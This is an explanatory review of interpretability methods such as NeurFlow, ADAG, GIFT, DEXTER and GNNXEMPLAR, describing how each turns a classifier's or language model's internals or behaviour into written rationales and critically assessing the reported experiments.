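NeurFlow starts with the images that the network assigns to one class, such as gull, and cuts them into roughly 2,500 overlapping patches at full, half and quarter size. It then defines what a neuron responds to as the 50 patches that activate that neuron most strongly.

The next step is to find the neurons in the layer below that matter most to a given neuron. Cao and colleagues call these its core concept neurons and usually allow 16 of them. In principle they are the 16 whose removal changes the neuron's top 50 patches the most. If only 5 of the original 50 patches are still in the top 50 after the removal, the overlap is 0.1, and a lower overlap means a better choice. Nobody can search for the best set directly, because there are more than 10³⁹ ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 2,048. The program instead gives each lower neuron an importance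 score:

importance of s for a = Σ x × (average slope of a as x rises from 0 to its actual value), summed over a's top patches

Here a is the upper neuron's activation, x is the activation of the lower neuron s, and the slope is how fast a changes as x changes. The technique, called integrated gradients, averages the slope because the relationship may be curved. If a were the square of x, and x were 3, the slope would climb from 0 to 6 and average 3. The importance would be 3 × 3 = 9, which equals a. Using only the final slope would give 6 × 3 = 18. The 16 neurons with the largest importance, ignoring sign, become the core neurons. The program starts at the class score, finds its core neurons, then finds the core neurons of each of those, and continues downwards to produce a tree.

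To handle neurons that respond to more than one thing, the program then sorts each neuron's 50 patches into clusters, grouping patches that produce similar activations in the layer below. A neuron might have one cluster of feathers and another of pine needles. Each lower neuron gets a separate connection to each cluster, with a weight equal to its importance on those patches divided by the sum of the absolute importance scores of all the core neurons. If there were three core neurons, with importance scores of 6, 3 and −1 on the feather patches, their weights would be 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1.

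Finally, the program groups neurons that have similar clusters of patches. A neuron with two kinds of patch can belong to two groups. The weight between two groups is the sum of the weights between their neurons, so if the first two lower neurons in the example formed a "white surface" group, its weight for the feathers neuron would be 0.9. GPT-4o, a multimodal model, captions each group's patches in a sentence or two. It also compares them with the patches of the strongest groups in the layer below and describes how the lower features form the higher one.

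### What the tests of NeurFlow measured

Cao and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50 and on GoogLeNet, another image classifier. Removing the core neurons changed a neuron's top patches more, on average, than removing random sets of the same size, and only a few random sets did better. Random sets are a weak baseline, so the method was also compared with an older rule that picks the lower neurons with the largest connecting weights. Removing the core neurons left 8.2 percentage points less overlap with the original top patches than that rule did in ResNet-50, but only 1.3 points less in GoogLeNet. The importance scores of single neurons correlated with the change in top patches at above 0.6 in every layer tested, but the correlation weakened as the sets grew towards 50 neurons.

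To test whether the core neurons matter for classification, the researchers took 50 random classes and switched off either the core neurons or all the others. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, switching off the core neurons reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping random ones. In ResNet-50, keeping 50 percent more neurons brought almost no improvement, so 16 per neuron seems to be enough there. In GoogLeNet, the extra neurons raised performance by 25 percent at one layer, so the original set had left out some useful neurons.

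The second half of this experiment is weaker evidence about how the network chooses among classes than it seems. Its description doesn't mention images from other classes, so a stripped-down network that labeled every image "bee" could have passed. Explaining why the network chooses "bee" over "fly" also requires identifying the neurons that prevent it from labeling flies as bees.

The choice of core neurons also depends on the method. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, NeurFlow's neurons in ResNet-50 overlapped at 0.72 with those from NeuronMCT, which looks for neurons critical to the output. The overlap with NeuCEPT, which has much the same aim, was only 0.49.

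The most convincing result concerns bees. Earlier researchers had suspected, from recurring words in image captions, that ResNet-50 relied on flower petals to recognise bees. In a late layer, NeurFlow found three groups of neurons for the bee class, which responded to pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Most images wrongly classified as bees scored high for petals and green background. When Cao and colleagues switched off either of those two groups, the network stopped predicting "bee", while switching off random neurons made a negligible difference. The images whose bee score fell most when each group was off did contain the feature that group responded to. A caption study can show only that flowers and the prediction "bee" occur together, but this experiment shows that neurons which respond to flowers help produce the prediction.

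Cao and colleagues do not run such a check on GPT-4o's captions. They show the captions for one class, the great white shark, and judge them correct, but do not score them.

### Tracing the capital of Texas

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each by scoring every token in its vocabulary, so it is a classifier with a very large number of classes. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically groups and describes the neurons behind such choices. In one test case, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, such as Dallas. Researchers had already studied this task by hand and concluded that the model first recalls the state and then its capital, so the automatic results could be compared with theirs.

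ADAG first decides which neurons to keep. On each prompt, it gives every neuron an attribution score:

attribution = m × ∂(y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ + y₅)/∂m

where m is the neuron's activation, y₁ to y₅ are the five highest token scores, and ∂/∂m is the slope with respect to m. The slopes come from a simplified version of the network in which each curved operation multiplies its input by a constant, fixed for that prompt. The program keeps the neurons whose attribution exceeds 0.5 percent of the five scores' total.

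Because a neuron's attribution is the sum of its five scores, a neuron that raises "Austin" by 1 and lowers "Texas" by 1 has an attribution of zero. The program discards it, although it widens Austin's lead over Texas by 2. The neurons that best separate the leading candidates may therefore never appear in the explanation.

Each neuron that remains gets two profiles for each prompt:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

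output contribution to candidate j = m × ∂yⱼ/∂m

The vector xᵢ represents the i-th token of the prompt, and yⱼ is the score of the j-th candidate for the next token. The first profile shows which words caused the neuron to activate. The second shows the neuron's effect on each candidate, and has the same form as a last-layer contribution, with the slope in place of the weight. A neuron involved in recalling Texas might have a high input attribution for "Dallas" and a high output contribution to "Austin".

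To form groups, the program compares every pair of neurons on both profiles, using cosine similarity (1 for profiles that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones). It sets negative similarities to zero, takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, and averages the result over the prompts on which both neurons survived. The harmonic mean is zero if either similarity is zero, so two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions do not count as similar. An ordinary mean would count them as partly similar. Spectral clustering then treats the similarities as link strengths in a network and divides the neurons into tightly linked groups.

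Arora and colleagues chose 64 groups by hand. No pair of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, whereas 10.3 percent of pairs did under a standard clustering method. But the groups were not very distinct, so the boundaries between them are probably somewhat arbitrary. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are compact and well separated, was only 0.19.

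For the descriptions, the program averages the profiles over the neurons in a group. One language model reads the averaged profiles, prompt by prompt, and proposes a description. Another sees the prompts and the description, but not the profiles, and predicts the numbers. The correlation between its predictions and the real numbers is the description's score. Arora and colleagues compared machine descriptions with an expert's on eight groups that they had assembled by hand in earlier work:

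| Group | Input, human | Input, machine | Output, human | Output, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
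| Mean | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The machine was about as good as the expert at describing what activates a group and clearly better at describing its effects. The comparison favored the machine, because the table uses the best of 20 machine descriptions, chosen by the same scoring method. The test is still more demanding than asking people whether a description sounds right, since a vague description gives the second model little to predict from.

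The researchers also switched off the groups that ADAG had found automatically. On the Dallas prompt, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", its top answer became "Texas", at 93.4 percent. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" fell to 52.7 percent and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 percent. Both results fit the two-step explanation. Most of the other groups made little difference when switched off individually.

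A third group was labeled "not[southern capitals]", where "not" marks a group that suppresses something. Switching it off raised "Austin" to 98.4 percent, which fits the label. The label fit less well on a Georgia prompt, where the model prefers the wrong answer, "Georgia", and "Atlanta" stays at about 33 percent when any of several unimportant groups is off. Switching off "not[southern capitals]" should have raised "Atlanta", but it lowered it to 26.6 percent. The label "state name bias" fit better on the same prompt, since that group was the only one of the 20 tested whose removal put "Atlanta" first. The discussion of consistency returns to whether the same groups play the same role on every input.

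### Reading the weights directly

These methods translate a network's numbers into words, which would be easier if a language model could read the numbers directly. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can tell what a small network was trained to do from its raw weights. Given the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network and no tools, it identified the game as Breakout with 99 percent confidence. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (honnibal, 2026) reports that it named all four games in that experiment correctly.

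Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, points out that the game prompts explained what each input channel represented, such as the player or the obstacles, which gave the model a start on the meaning. Ahmed tried image classifiers without that help. The networks had about 125,000 weights, and a different language model, Claude Opus 5.5, received all of them as text, with no tools, no class names and no way to run the network. These are some of the answers:

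| Training images | Classifier's accuracy | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 82.4% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, classes in a new order | 82.4% | CIFAR-10, in the usual order | 72% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 97.8% | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 80% |
| Fast food | 54.7% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| SAT-6 (satellite images) | 99.6% | CIFAR-10, animals only | 70% |

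Claude seems to have defaulted to CIFAR-10 and MNIST, two of the best-known image collections in the field. Its arithmetic was often right. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it noticed that the output weights divide the ten classes into a group of four (the vehicles) and a group of six (the animals). It also worked out that another network had stopped training after about three updates, partly by using stored statistics that start at 1 and keep 90 percent of their old value at each update (0.9³ is about 0.73).

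The reordered network shows that Claude could do this arithmetic and still name the classes wrongly. Ahmed moved the vehicles to different positions in the list of outputs, which changed only the numbering of the network's decisions. Claude found the group of four in its new place, but it named the classes as if they were in the standard order, and all nine of its interpretations of pairs were wrong. It described the outputs for automobile, ship and truck as four-legged animals. In the satellite network, it correctly found that a feature it called "dark green" favoured output 4, but it called that output "frog" when the class was trees.

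Claude also did little to follow signals through the middle layers. In a session on a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, it reported tracing the class evidence for only 7 of 77 channels. It sampled 10 of the 78 hidden neurons and concluded that the evidence was strongest at the top of the image, where an animal's head might be. Across all 78, it was strongest in the second of four rows.

Most of these were single runs of one model, and the prompt for the reordered network encouraged the model to name a well-known dataset, though the later prompt for the satellite network did not. It may also be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights by hand. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports a related difficulty even in a language model trained for the task. The model learned to predict the outputs of tiny ten-class networks from their weights with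 99 percent accuracy, but only when ordinary code split the calculation into steps and handled the parts between them. When it had to compute one whole block at once, its accuracy stayed at 45 percent, which it could reach while ignoring that block's weights. It also gave no explanations for its predictions.

Better models or a calculator may well fix the tracing. Doing without neuron descriptions is a harder problem, because the weights determine what a network would do with any input but not which inputs it will get. The averages in a network-level rationale depend on how often each neuron is active on real photographs, and this can't be worked out from the weights alone. Neuron descriptions supply this information because they come from running real images through the network. For example, a few of the patches that activate the "dark green" feature would have shown trees. Giving Claude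 the class names would also have prevented "frog", but Claude could then easily have written a sensible explanation of how anyone recognises trees, whatever the weights contained.

### Who writes the account

NeurFlow ends with a separate captioned tree for each class, and ADAG ends with a graph of labelled groups. Neither has a step for writing a single account of the decision. In ADAG, Claude Opus 4.6 only condenses each group's descriptions into a label of one to three words. The sentence "the model recalls the state and then its capital" came from people who had studied such graphs by hand. The labels are also not very stable. The paper has two lists of labels for what appear to be the same 64 groups, and group 8 is "not[factual city answers]" in one and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the other.

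An account written from the graph alone would be incomplete, because a weight between two groups gives the size of an effect but not how the effects combine. Suppose the feathers neuron depends equally on a "white surface" group and a "fine lines" group. It might add the two, so that either is enough to activate it, or it might activate only when both are present. NeurFlow measures the weights on the patches that activate the neuron most, where both features are likely to be present, so each group would get a weight of 0.5 in either case. But a smooth white plane would activate the neuron only in the first case.

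NeurFlow can measure the links in a chain of groups on different patches. It measures the link from lines to feathers on the patches that most activate the feathers neuron, and the link from feathers to gull on the patches that most activate the gull score. The complete chain from lines to gull therefore may not describe what happens in any one patch. ADAG avoids this problem by computing all its scores on the same prompts and relating every group directly to the input words and the candidate answers.

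The trees also explain one class at a time. Cao and colleagues did not try using them to compare two classes, but this would be fairly easy, since the importance scores for "gull minus plane" on a given set of patches are the scores for gull minus the scores for plane.

A language model needs the right information to write the explanation. NeurFlow tells GPT-4o that the lower groups combine to form the higher one and asks it to describe how, but gives it only the image patches, not activations or weights. GPT-4o can answer that nothing matches, but any mechanism it describes is a guess based on the pictures. A sentence such as "grey surfaces and curved edges form a fin" would sound just as plausible if the network did something else.

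Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, object more generally that using a language model as the explainer replaces one black box with another. They worked on language models, using an auxiliary network whose units are easier to describe than neurons. One of their methods, WeightLens, works without an explainer. It uses the weights to find tokens that should activate a unit, runs each token through the network, and keeps the ones that do. For units that respond to particular tokens, its descriptions were at least as good as those from methods with an explainer, but it gives no stable description of units that depend on context. Their other method, CircuitLens, still uses an explainer, but first hides every input token that did not help to activate the unit, to reduce guesswork.

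WeightLens doesn't need a person or another model to write its descriptions because a language model's inputs are already words. An image classifier takes in pixels, and only its classes have names, so a person or another model has to look at the patches and name them.

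## Inferring the rationale from what the classifier does

Someone who could not see the gull network's neurons could still work out much of its rationale from its decisions. If feathers favour gull over plane, painting feathers onto a picture of a plane should push the decision towards gull, and removing them from a picture of a gull should push it away. Because a rationale is a claim about decisions, we should be able to guess it from some decisions and check it against others.

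The case for inferring the rationale from behaviour is strong. Combining neuron descriptions into an account keeps their errors and adds new ones, and fluent prose makes both hard to notice. An account of behaviour makes predictions that anyone with an image editor can test. This approach also applies equally to convolutional networks, vision transformers and whatever replaces them.

Changing the input also produces contrasts without extra effort, because a decision that flips always flips from one class to another. If we replace the feathers with metal in the photograph of a gull above the sea, the scores are 1 for gull, 2 for plane and 4 for boat, so the network answers "boat". If we also remove the water, the scores are 0, 3 and 2, and the answer is "plane". From these two edits we can tell, without knowing the weights, that water separates boats from planes in this network.

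The hard part is knowing which edits to try, because a real photograph can be changed in endless ways and researchers can only test the rules they think of.

### Four stages from pictures to a rule

*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) uses the classifier itself to find the edits. The procedure has four stages, and the 2026 journal version keeps the same design.

First, a generator searches for a small, realistic change to an image that flips the classifier's decision. The changed image is called a counterfactual input. The change has to be realistic because image classifiers also change their answers in response to faint patterns of noise that mean nothing to a person, and such a change couldn't be explained in words. The search runs calculations through the classifier, so GIFT would not work on a network that returns only answers, but it doesn't require knowing what any neuron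 responds to.

Next, a captioning model describes the difference between the two images, for example that a red object became purple. A single caption is ambiguous. If a red metal ball turned brown, the classifier could be responding to red objects, red metal objects or the absence of brown ones.

A language model then reads all the captions, along with the direction in which each decision flipped, and proposes rules that would explain most of the flips. The classes are labeled only 0 and 1. This precaution is useful because a model given the class name "gull" could propose feathers without using the evidence.

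Finally, GIFT tests the proposed rules. A model that answers questions about images checks which test images contain the concept in each rule, such as "red object". From this the program calculates how much of the uncertainty about the concept's presence disappears once we know the classifier's decision, and drops the concepts with the weakest correlation. For the rest, an image editor adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it. The causal concept effect is

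effect = average of (D with the concept − D without it), over all test images

where D is 1 if the classifier chooses the class in question and 0 if it does not. In each pair, one image is the original and the other is the edited version. Zablocki and colleagues also report the share of images on which the edit flips the decision in the expected direction, as an estimate of how often the concept is both necessary and sufficient for the class. Suppose that, out of 200 images, 60 flip as expected and 10 flip the other way. The share is then 30 percent and the effect is 25 percent, so a gap between the two numbers shows that the concept sometimes works in reverse.

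The testing stage is needed because the captioning model and the language model can both produce unfounded claims. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) had models that process both images and text answer questions about pictures and explain their answers. They then edited the pictures to change what the explanations cited. Across 120 examples, they found large gaps between the reasons given and what actually affected the answers.

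### Hidden rules, old faces and a planted bias

The first test of GIFT used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple coloured objects. The researchers trained 12 classifiers, each on a rule such as "contains a cyan object" or "contains a yellow rubber object", and did not give GIFT the rules. GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of the 12 classifiers.

The method failed on a classifier that looked for red metal objects. The language model proposed only "red object" and "metal object", which had effects of 42.9 and 11.6 percent. When the researchers combined the two by hand, "red metal object" had an effect of 61.6 percent. The testing stage only scores the explanations it is given, so it could not identify the right one until the researchers supplied it.

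Describing the changes was essential. When the captioning model described each image in a pair separately, instead of how the two differed, the language model found the right rule for only 4 of the 12 classifiers. With descriptions of the changes, as few as three pairs of images were enough.

These results are impressive, but the effect sizes are surprisingly low. The classifiers followed their rules with accuracies of 96.3 to 99.3 percent, so the effect of the true rule should have been close to 100 percent, but it ranged from 24.2 to 71.7 percent. The editor or the question-answering model must often have failed, perhaps by leaving a metal object in a scene that should have had none. The scores are still useful for ranking rules for the same classifier, but a score of 30 percent could mean that a rule is mostly false or that it is exactly right but hard to draw. Even the rankings can be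 close. For one classifier that detected metal objects, the true rule scored 37.4 percent and "red metal object" scored 36.4 percent, a difference of about two of the 200 test images.

The choice of rules also helped, because Zablocki and colleagues left out rules that depended on changes in shape or size, which the captioning model could not describe.

The second test was more realistic. The classifier labelled photographs of celebrities' faces, from a collection called CelebA, as young or old, and nobody knew its rule in advance. These are some of the results for "old", in percent:

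| Concept | Causal effect | Flips as expected | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 11.5 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| Forehead wrinkles | 6.5 | 7.0 | 26.4 |
| Neck wrinkles | 3.0 | 3.5 | 28.1 |
| Receding hairline | 2.0 | 5.0 | 29.9 |
| Glasses and receding hairline | 24.6 | 25.4 | 61.4 |
| Glasses, forehead wrinkles and eye wrinkles | 26.8 | 28.9 | 65.6 |

A receding hairline had the strongest correlation of any single concept with the network calling a face old, but the weakest effect on that decision. Someone who looked only at which faces the network called old would have ranked these concepts in almost the reverse order of their effects. Glasses probably matter because wearing them is correlated with the label "old" in the training data.

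Even the best combination flipped fewer than three in ten decisions. The editor may be partly responsible, as it was for CLEVR, but counting flipped decisions also misses smaller effects. If "young" leads by 3 points for a face and a receding hairline reduces that lead by 2, the decision stays the same and the hairline is counted as having no effect. Glasses and a receding hairline together flipped more decisions than the sum of their separate shares, as we would expect if the network adds up evidence until it crosses a threshold. Measuring the change in the class scores would show the smaller effects. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (Penzel, 2026) comes closer to this by changing a property gradually and tracking the prediction, though only for one input at a time.

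The third test used a classifier that predicts from dashboard camera images whether a car can turn right. Earlier researchers had deliberately biased it by labelling every training image with a vehicle on the left as "cannot turn right". GIFT produced three reasons for that answer: dense traffic (an effect of 51 percent), dense traffic in the left lane (45 percent) and dense traffic close to the car (27 percent).

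GIFT found the planted bias, which was hard to spot. People who studied the images and the classifier's decisions missed it, as did language models that had to imagine possible biases. Of the people who saw pairs of counterfactual images, 65 percent found it. But GIFT ranked the bias below the harmless-sounding "dense traffic", and adding dense traffic to a picture may well put vehicles in the left lane too. A useful check would be to measure the effect of heavy traffic everywhere except the left lane. The correlations hint that the lane matters, since they were 10.3 percent for traffic in the left lane and only 0.3 percent for traffic in the middle lane.

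All the classifiers in these tests had only two classes. For larger classifiers, Zablocki and colleagues suggest comparing each class with all the others together. This would bring back the problem of pooled rivals, which made water seem hardly to matter for gulls. It would be better to generate counterfactuals that end in a particular rival class, for the pairs of classes that the classifier confuses.

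### Drawing what the classifier wants to see

GIFT needs real images to start from. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) instead generates images that the classifier strongly assigns to a class, then uses a language model to identify what the images have in common.

DEXTER starts with a phrase such as "a picture of a" followed by several blanks. BERT, an older language model, fills in the blanks, and Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed phrase. The classifier then gives the target class a probability p for that image. The loss is −log p, which falls towards zero as p approaches 1. DEXTER works backwards through the classifier, the image generator and BERT to calculate how to reduce the loss. It adjusts only a short list of numbers placed in front of BERT's input, which influence the words BERT fills in.

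This chain is so long that the signal was often too weak to change anything. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second loss, which pulls BERT directly towards the words that have worked best so far. They score each word by its average loss across all the times BERT has chosen it, so the score doesn't depend on a single lucky picture. Finding the words takes about ten minutes per class. For reports on bias, DEXTER then generates 50 pictures that maximise the prediction of the class. One model captions them, and another instance of the same model writes a report from the captions.

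Carnemolla and colleagues' best-known example is the class "dog sled". They took the five neurons in the last hidden layer that were most active for this class, and used DEXTER to draw and describe what each one responds to. None of the five involved a sled. This example is less purely behavioural than the rest of the method because the targets were hidden neurons. The judgement that all five were incidental to the class also came from existing human annotations, not from DEXTER.

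In a user study, 100 people compared heatmaps of the regions that activated the neurons with pictures from DEXTER and from an earlier method called DiffExplainer. They more often matched DEXTER's pictures to the heatmaps by meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's by shape, texture and colour. They also saw at least some similarity more often with DEXTER's pictures. Participants judged whether pictures looked alike, so the study provides little evidence about the written explanations.

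For a more relevant test of the bias reports, the researchers trained two classifiers to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One learned from balanced data, and the other from data with too many men among the young and too many women among the old. People who knew about these biases rated the reports at 4.0 out of 5 on average. The researchers also ran real training images through the same captioning and report-writing steps, and compared the resulting reports with the originals using a standard measure of text similarity. The average similarity was 0.90 out of 1, but two reports about young faces, written by the same model in the same format, would be similar anyway.

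### Are the most exciting pictures typical?

The picture that most strongly excites a class may be unlike most of the pictures the classifier handles. Suppose each feature in the gull network is either present, with an activation of 1, or absent. The network gives "gull" a probability of 94 percent when feathers, sky and water are present, and 87 percent without the water. DEXTER would therefore look for words that put water in the picture, and its report would probably mention water as a regular feature of gulls. But in our invented data the average activation of water in gull photographs is 0.6, so 40 percent of them contain no water, and the network classifies those correctly too.

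The image generator can also add features of its own. Stable Diffusion may draw the sea behind a gull because most photographs of gulls have sea behind them, whether or not the sea affects the classifier. The language model receives only captions of the pictures, so it cannot distinguish the common features that came from the classifier from those that came from the generator. Carnemolla and colleagues addressed this by adding the most prominent feature in each report to the prompt. The classifier's response increased, which suggests that the feature does affect the classifier but doesn't show how often it occurs in real images.

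DEXTER's search for words finds something that the class name alone does not evoke, mainly for classes that the network recognises by incidental features, where a surprising explanation is most likely to be true. For 30 classes, the researchers generated 100 pictures per class and measured how reliably the pictures activated that class. For classes recognised by incidental features, DEXTER's prompts scored 63.0 and the class name alone scored 43.1. For classes recognised by the object itself, the scores were 87.9 and 86.4.

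The best evidence that DEXTER's words describe real data comes from an attempt to repair classifiers. One classifier had to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where few of the blond people are men. Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER's words for each class to find groups of matching photographs, then retrained the classifier to do well on its worst group. Accuracy on that group was 91.3 percent, compared with 47.7 percent after ordinary training. On a task with water birds and land birds, the figures were 90.5 and 62.6 percent. The words must therefore have picked out groups of real photographs that mattered. However, this shows only that the words apply to some of the data, and a rationale must also account for the rest.

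### More than one rule for a class

Pictures generated from a single prompt are likely to show only one way of belonging to a class. Other methods allow several rules and measure how much of the data each one covers, which is safer when nobody knows whether the classifier is consistent.

*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) infers the rationale of graph neural networks, which classify the items in a network of links, from what they do. In a citation network, for example, the classifier assigns each paper to a research topic using the paper's words and the papers it is linked to.

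Their method chooses a few typical items for each class, called exemplars. It works with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the network represents each item internally, so it does look inside the network, though not at individual neurons. For every item, the program finds the nearest neighbours that the network assigns to the same class. An exemplar represents all the items that have it among their nearest neighbours, and the coverage of a set of exemplars is

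coverage = number of items that at least one exemplar represents ÷ number of training items

The program adds one exemplar at a time, always choosing the one that increases coverage most. This guarantees at least 63 percent of the best coverage possible with the same number of exemplars.

A language model then writes a short piece of code that should return "true" for the items an exemplar represents and "false" for others. The program gives the model the items that the code misclassified, and the model revises the code until it is accurate enough or the attempts run out. Finally, the model translates the code into a sentence. The explanation of a class joins these sentences with "or", so an item belongs to the class if it fits any of them.

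On eight datasets, these explanations agreed with the network's decisions on 78 to 93 percent of test items. Three older methods, which look for repeated patterns of links, reached at most 56 percent and often produced nothing usable. In a survey, 60 people preferred the text to a drawing of the links in 200 of 300 comparisons.

In a dataset of active and inactive website users, inactive users mostly have links to active ones, but the rule for "inactive" described users whose neighbours were also inactive. Armgaan and colleagues checked and found that the network was wrongly classifying the neighbours as inactive too. An explanation of a classifier should describe how the network behaves, and this rule did so correctly even though it was wrong about the users.

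A weakness of the method is that its rules can explain one decision by pointing to others. The language model receives the classes that the network predicts for each item's neighbours, so it can produce a rule such as "most of its neighbours are inactive", which doesn't explain how the network classified those neighbours. Armgaan and colleagues also measure agreement on existing items without changing any of them, so a rule can score well by describing something that merely accompanies the real cause, as a receding hairline did for old faces.

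In *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) start with photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects, and alter them before writing any rules. For each photograph, the program blurs everything and then restores objects one at a time until the class score is at least 95 percent of its original value. It keeps the smallest sets of objects that reach this score, and there are often several for one photograph. To explain a class, it repeatedly chooses the set that accounts for the most photographs not yet covered.

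The largest entries for "bedroom" were:

| Objects that are enough | Share of bedroom images |
|---|---|
| Bed | 26% |
| Wall and bed | 25% |
| Wall and background | 7% |
| Wall and sofa | 5% |
| Wall | 4% |
| Wall, floor and bed | 3% |

The rules "bed" and "wall and bed" describe different photographs, although in ordinary logic the first would make the second redundant. Both are needed because for a quarter of the bedrooms, the bed alone did not restore enough of the score. The table does not show what was different about those beds. With 20 such rules per class, the explanations covered about 85 percent of images that the program had not used to build them.

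A wall gives little reason to choose "bedroom" over "living room". The 95 percent test uses only the score for one class, so a set of objects can pass it while supporting a rival class just as strongly. Vasu and colleagues recognise that rules for different classes can overlap, and also build a single ordered list of rules for all the classes, in which the first rule that fits an image determines its class. This list is close to a network-level rationale, but it is much less accurate. On photographs of ten kinds of scene, it matched the classifier's decision 73.5 percent of the time for one network and 75.7 percent for another. On a dataset of objects and their parts, it matched 50.3 and 53.5 percent of the time.

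The paper says the 75.7 percent figure explains about 85 percent of the network's behaviour, because the network itself is right only about 90 percent of the time. That adjustment seems mistaken, since the list is supposed to reproduce the network's decisions, including the wrong ones, so its score is 75.7 percent. The drop from 85 percent coverage to 50 to 76 percent agreement fairly indicates how much harder it is to explain a choice among classes than to list what is sufficient for one class.

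### Does the mechanism matter?

The main objection to all these methods is that networks that behave the same way may work differently inside. Suppose we replace the feathers neuron in the gull network with two copies of it, each with half the old weight for every class. Every picture still gets the same scores, but switching off one feathers neuron now removes only half of the evidence from feathers instead of all of it. A behavioural rationale fits both networks equally well.

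If the rationale is meant to describe the network's decisions, it has lost nothing, because the two networks will always put a picture in the same class. It is incomplete as an account of the computation itself. The missing part seems unimportant in this example, but it would matter more to someone who wanted to edit the network, because they would need to know which neurons to change.

The objection is much more serious for networks that behave alike only on the pictures someone has tried. The two earlier classifiers, one with a neuron for fine lines and the other with a neuron for white against blue, seem to behave alike until someone tries a picture of a white plane. Someone has to think of that test first, and looking inside the networks is one way to get the idea.

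Many people who ask for explanations do not need to know the mechanism. Vasu and colleagues point to European data protection law, which gives people a right to information about "the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. They argue that a person wants to know why the system labelled a particular photograph as it did, while an auditor wants to know which rules cover most of the data and whether any are suspicious. The company can give both of them this information and still keep the workings of its model private. A regulator who learns that vehicles in the left lane stop a car from turning right has enough information to demand a correction. Developers can sometimes make such a correction without finding the responsible neurons, as the retrained classifiers for blond hair and water birds show.

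That reply is convincing for known kinds of input and for biases that someone has put into words. It is weaker for unfamiliar inputs, where a rule based on past behaviour may stop working without warning. Armgaan and colleagues accept that their method cannot provide a detailed understanding of the mechanism, which they plan to study next. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* goes further, arguing that text becomes more faithful when a method first isolates the internal features that drive the decision.

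The two approaches can also be combined. The testing stage of GIFT accepts rules from any source, and Zablocki and colleagues encourage users to add their own. Some of these rules could come from neuron descriptions, such as the pink petals that NeurFlow linked to the class "bee". An image editor could then remove the petals from photographs of bees and add them to photographs of flies. If the description were wrong, the rule would fail the test instead of becoming a false sentence in the finished rationale.

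## Are neuron descriptions accurate enough to combine?

An explanation built from neuron descriptions will contain their errors, no matter how carefully it adds up the neurons' contributions. Researchers have documented several kinds of error in these descriptions and proposed a fix for each, though some have concluded that single neurons are the wrong things to describe.

### Looking only at the strongest activations

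MILAN describes a neuron from its 15 most activating images, and CLIP-Dissect usually uses 100. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much those images matter. They switched off the neurons in ResNet-50 one at a time and ran the network on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They defined a neuron's impact on an image as the average of its effects on the network's accuracy and on its loss (a penalty for giving the correct class a low probability). The table shows how much of a neuron's total impact, good or bad, came from its most activating images.

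| Images included | All layers | Last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2 percent | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10 percent | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top half | 77.5% | 84.6% |

In the last group of layers, each of the top images has about ten times the impact of an average image, but they are so few that they account for very little of what the neuron does.

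This matters more because some neurons respond to different things at different activation strengths. One neuron in ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. The older methods found only the snow. If the network used this neuron as evidence for a dog breed, the rationale would wrongly attribute the decision to snow.

However, these figures are averages over all the data, and a rationale for one class depends on what the neuron does for that class. The validation set has only 50 images per class, so a neuron used for a single class could have nearly all of that class's images among its top 100. The problem is worse for neurons that many classes share.

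Oikarinen and Weng's repair is to describe a neuron as a weighted mix of concepts:

activation ≈ u₁ × P(concept 1) + u₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Here P is the probability that a concept is present in the image, which the program takes from labels or from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. The program chooses the weights u to fit the neuron's activations on all the images, not just those that activate it most. It adds one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would not improve the fit enough.

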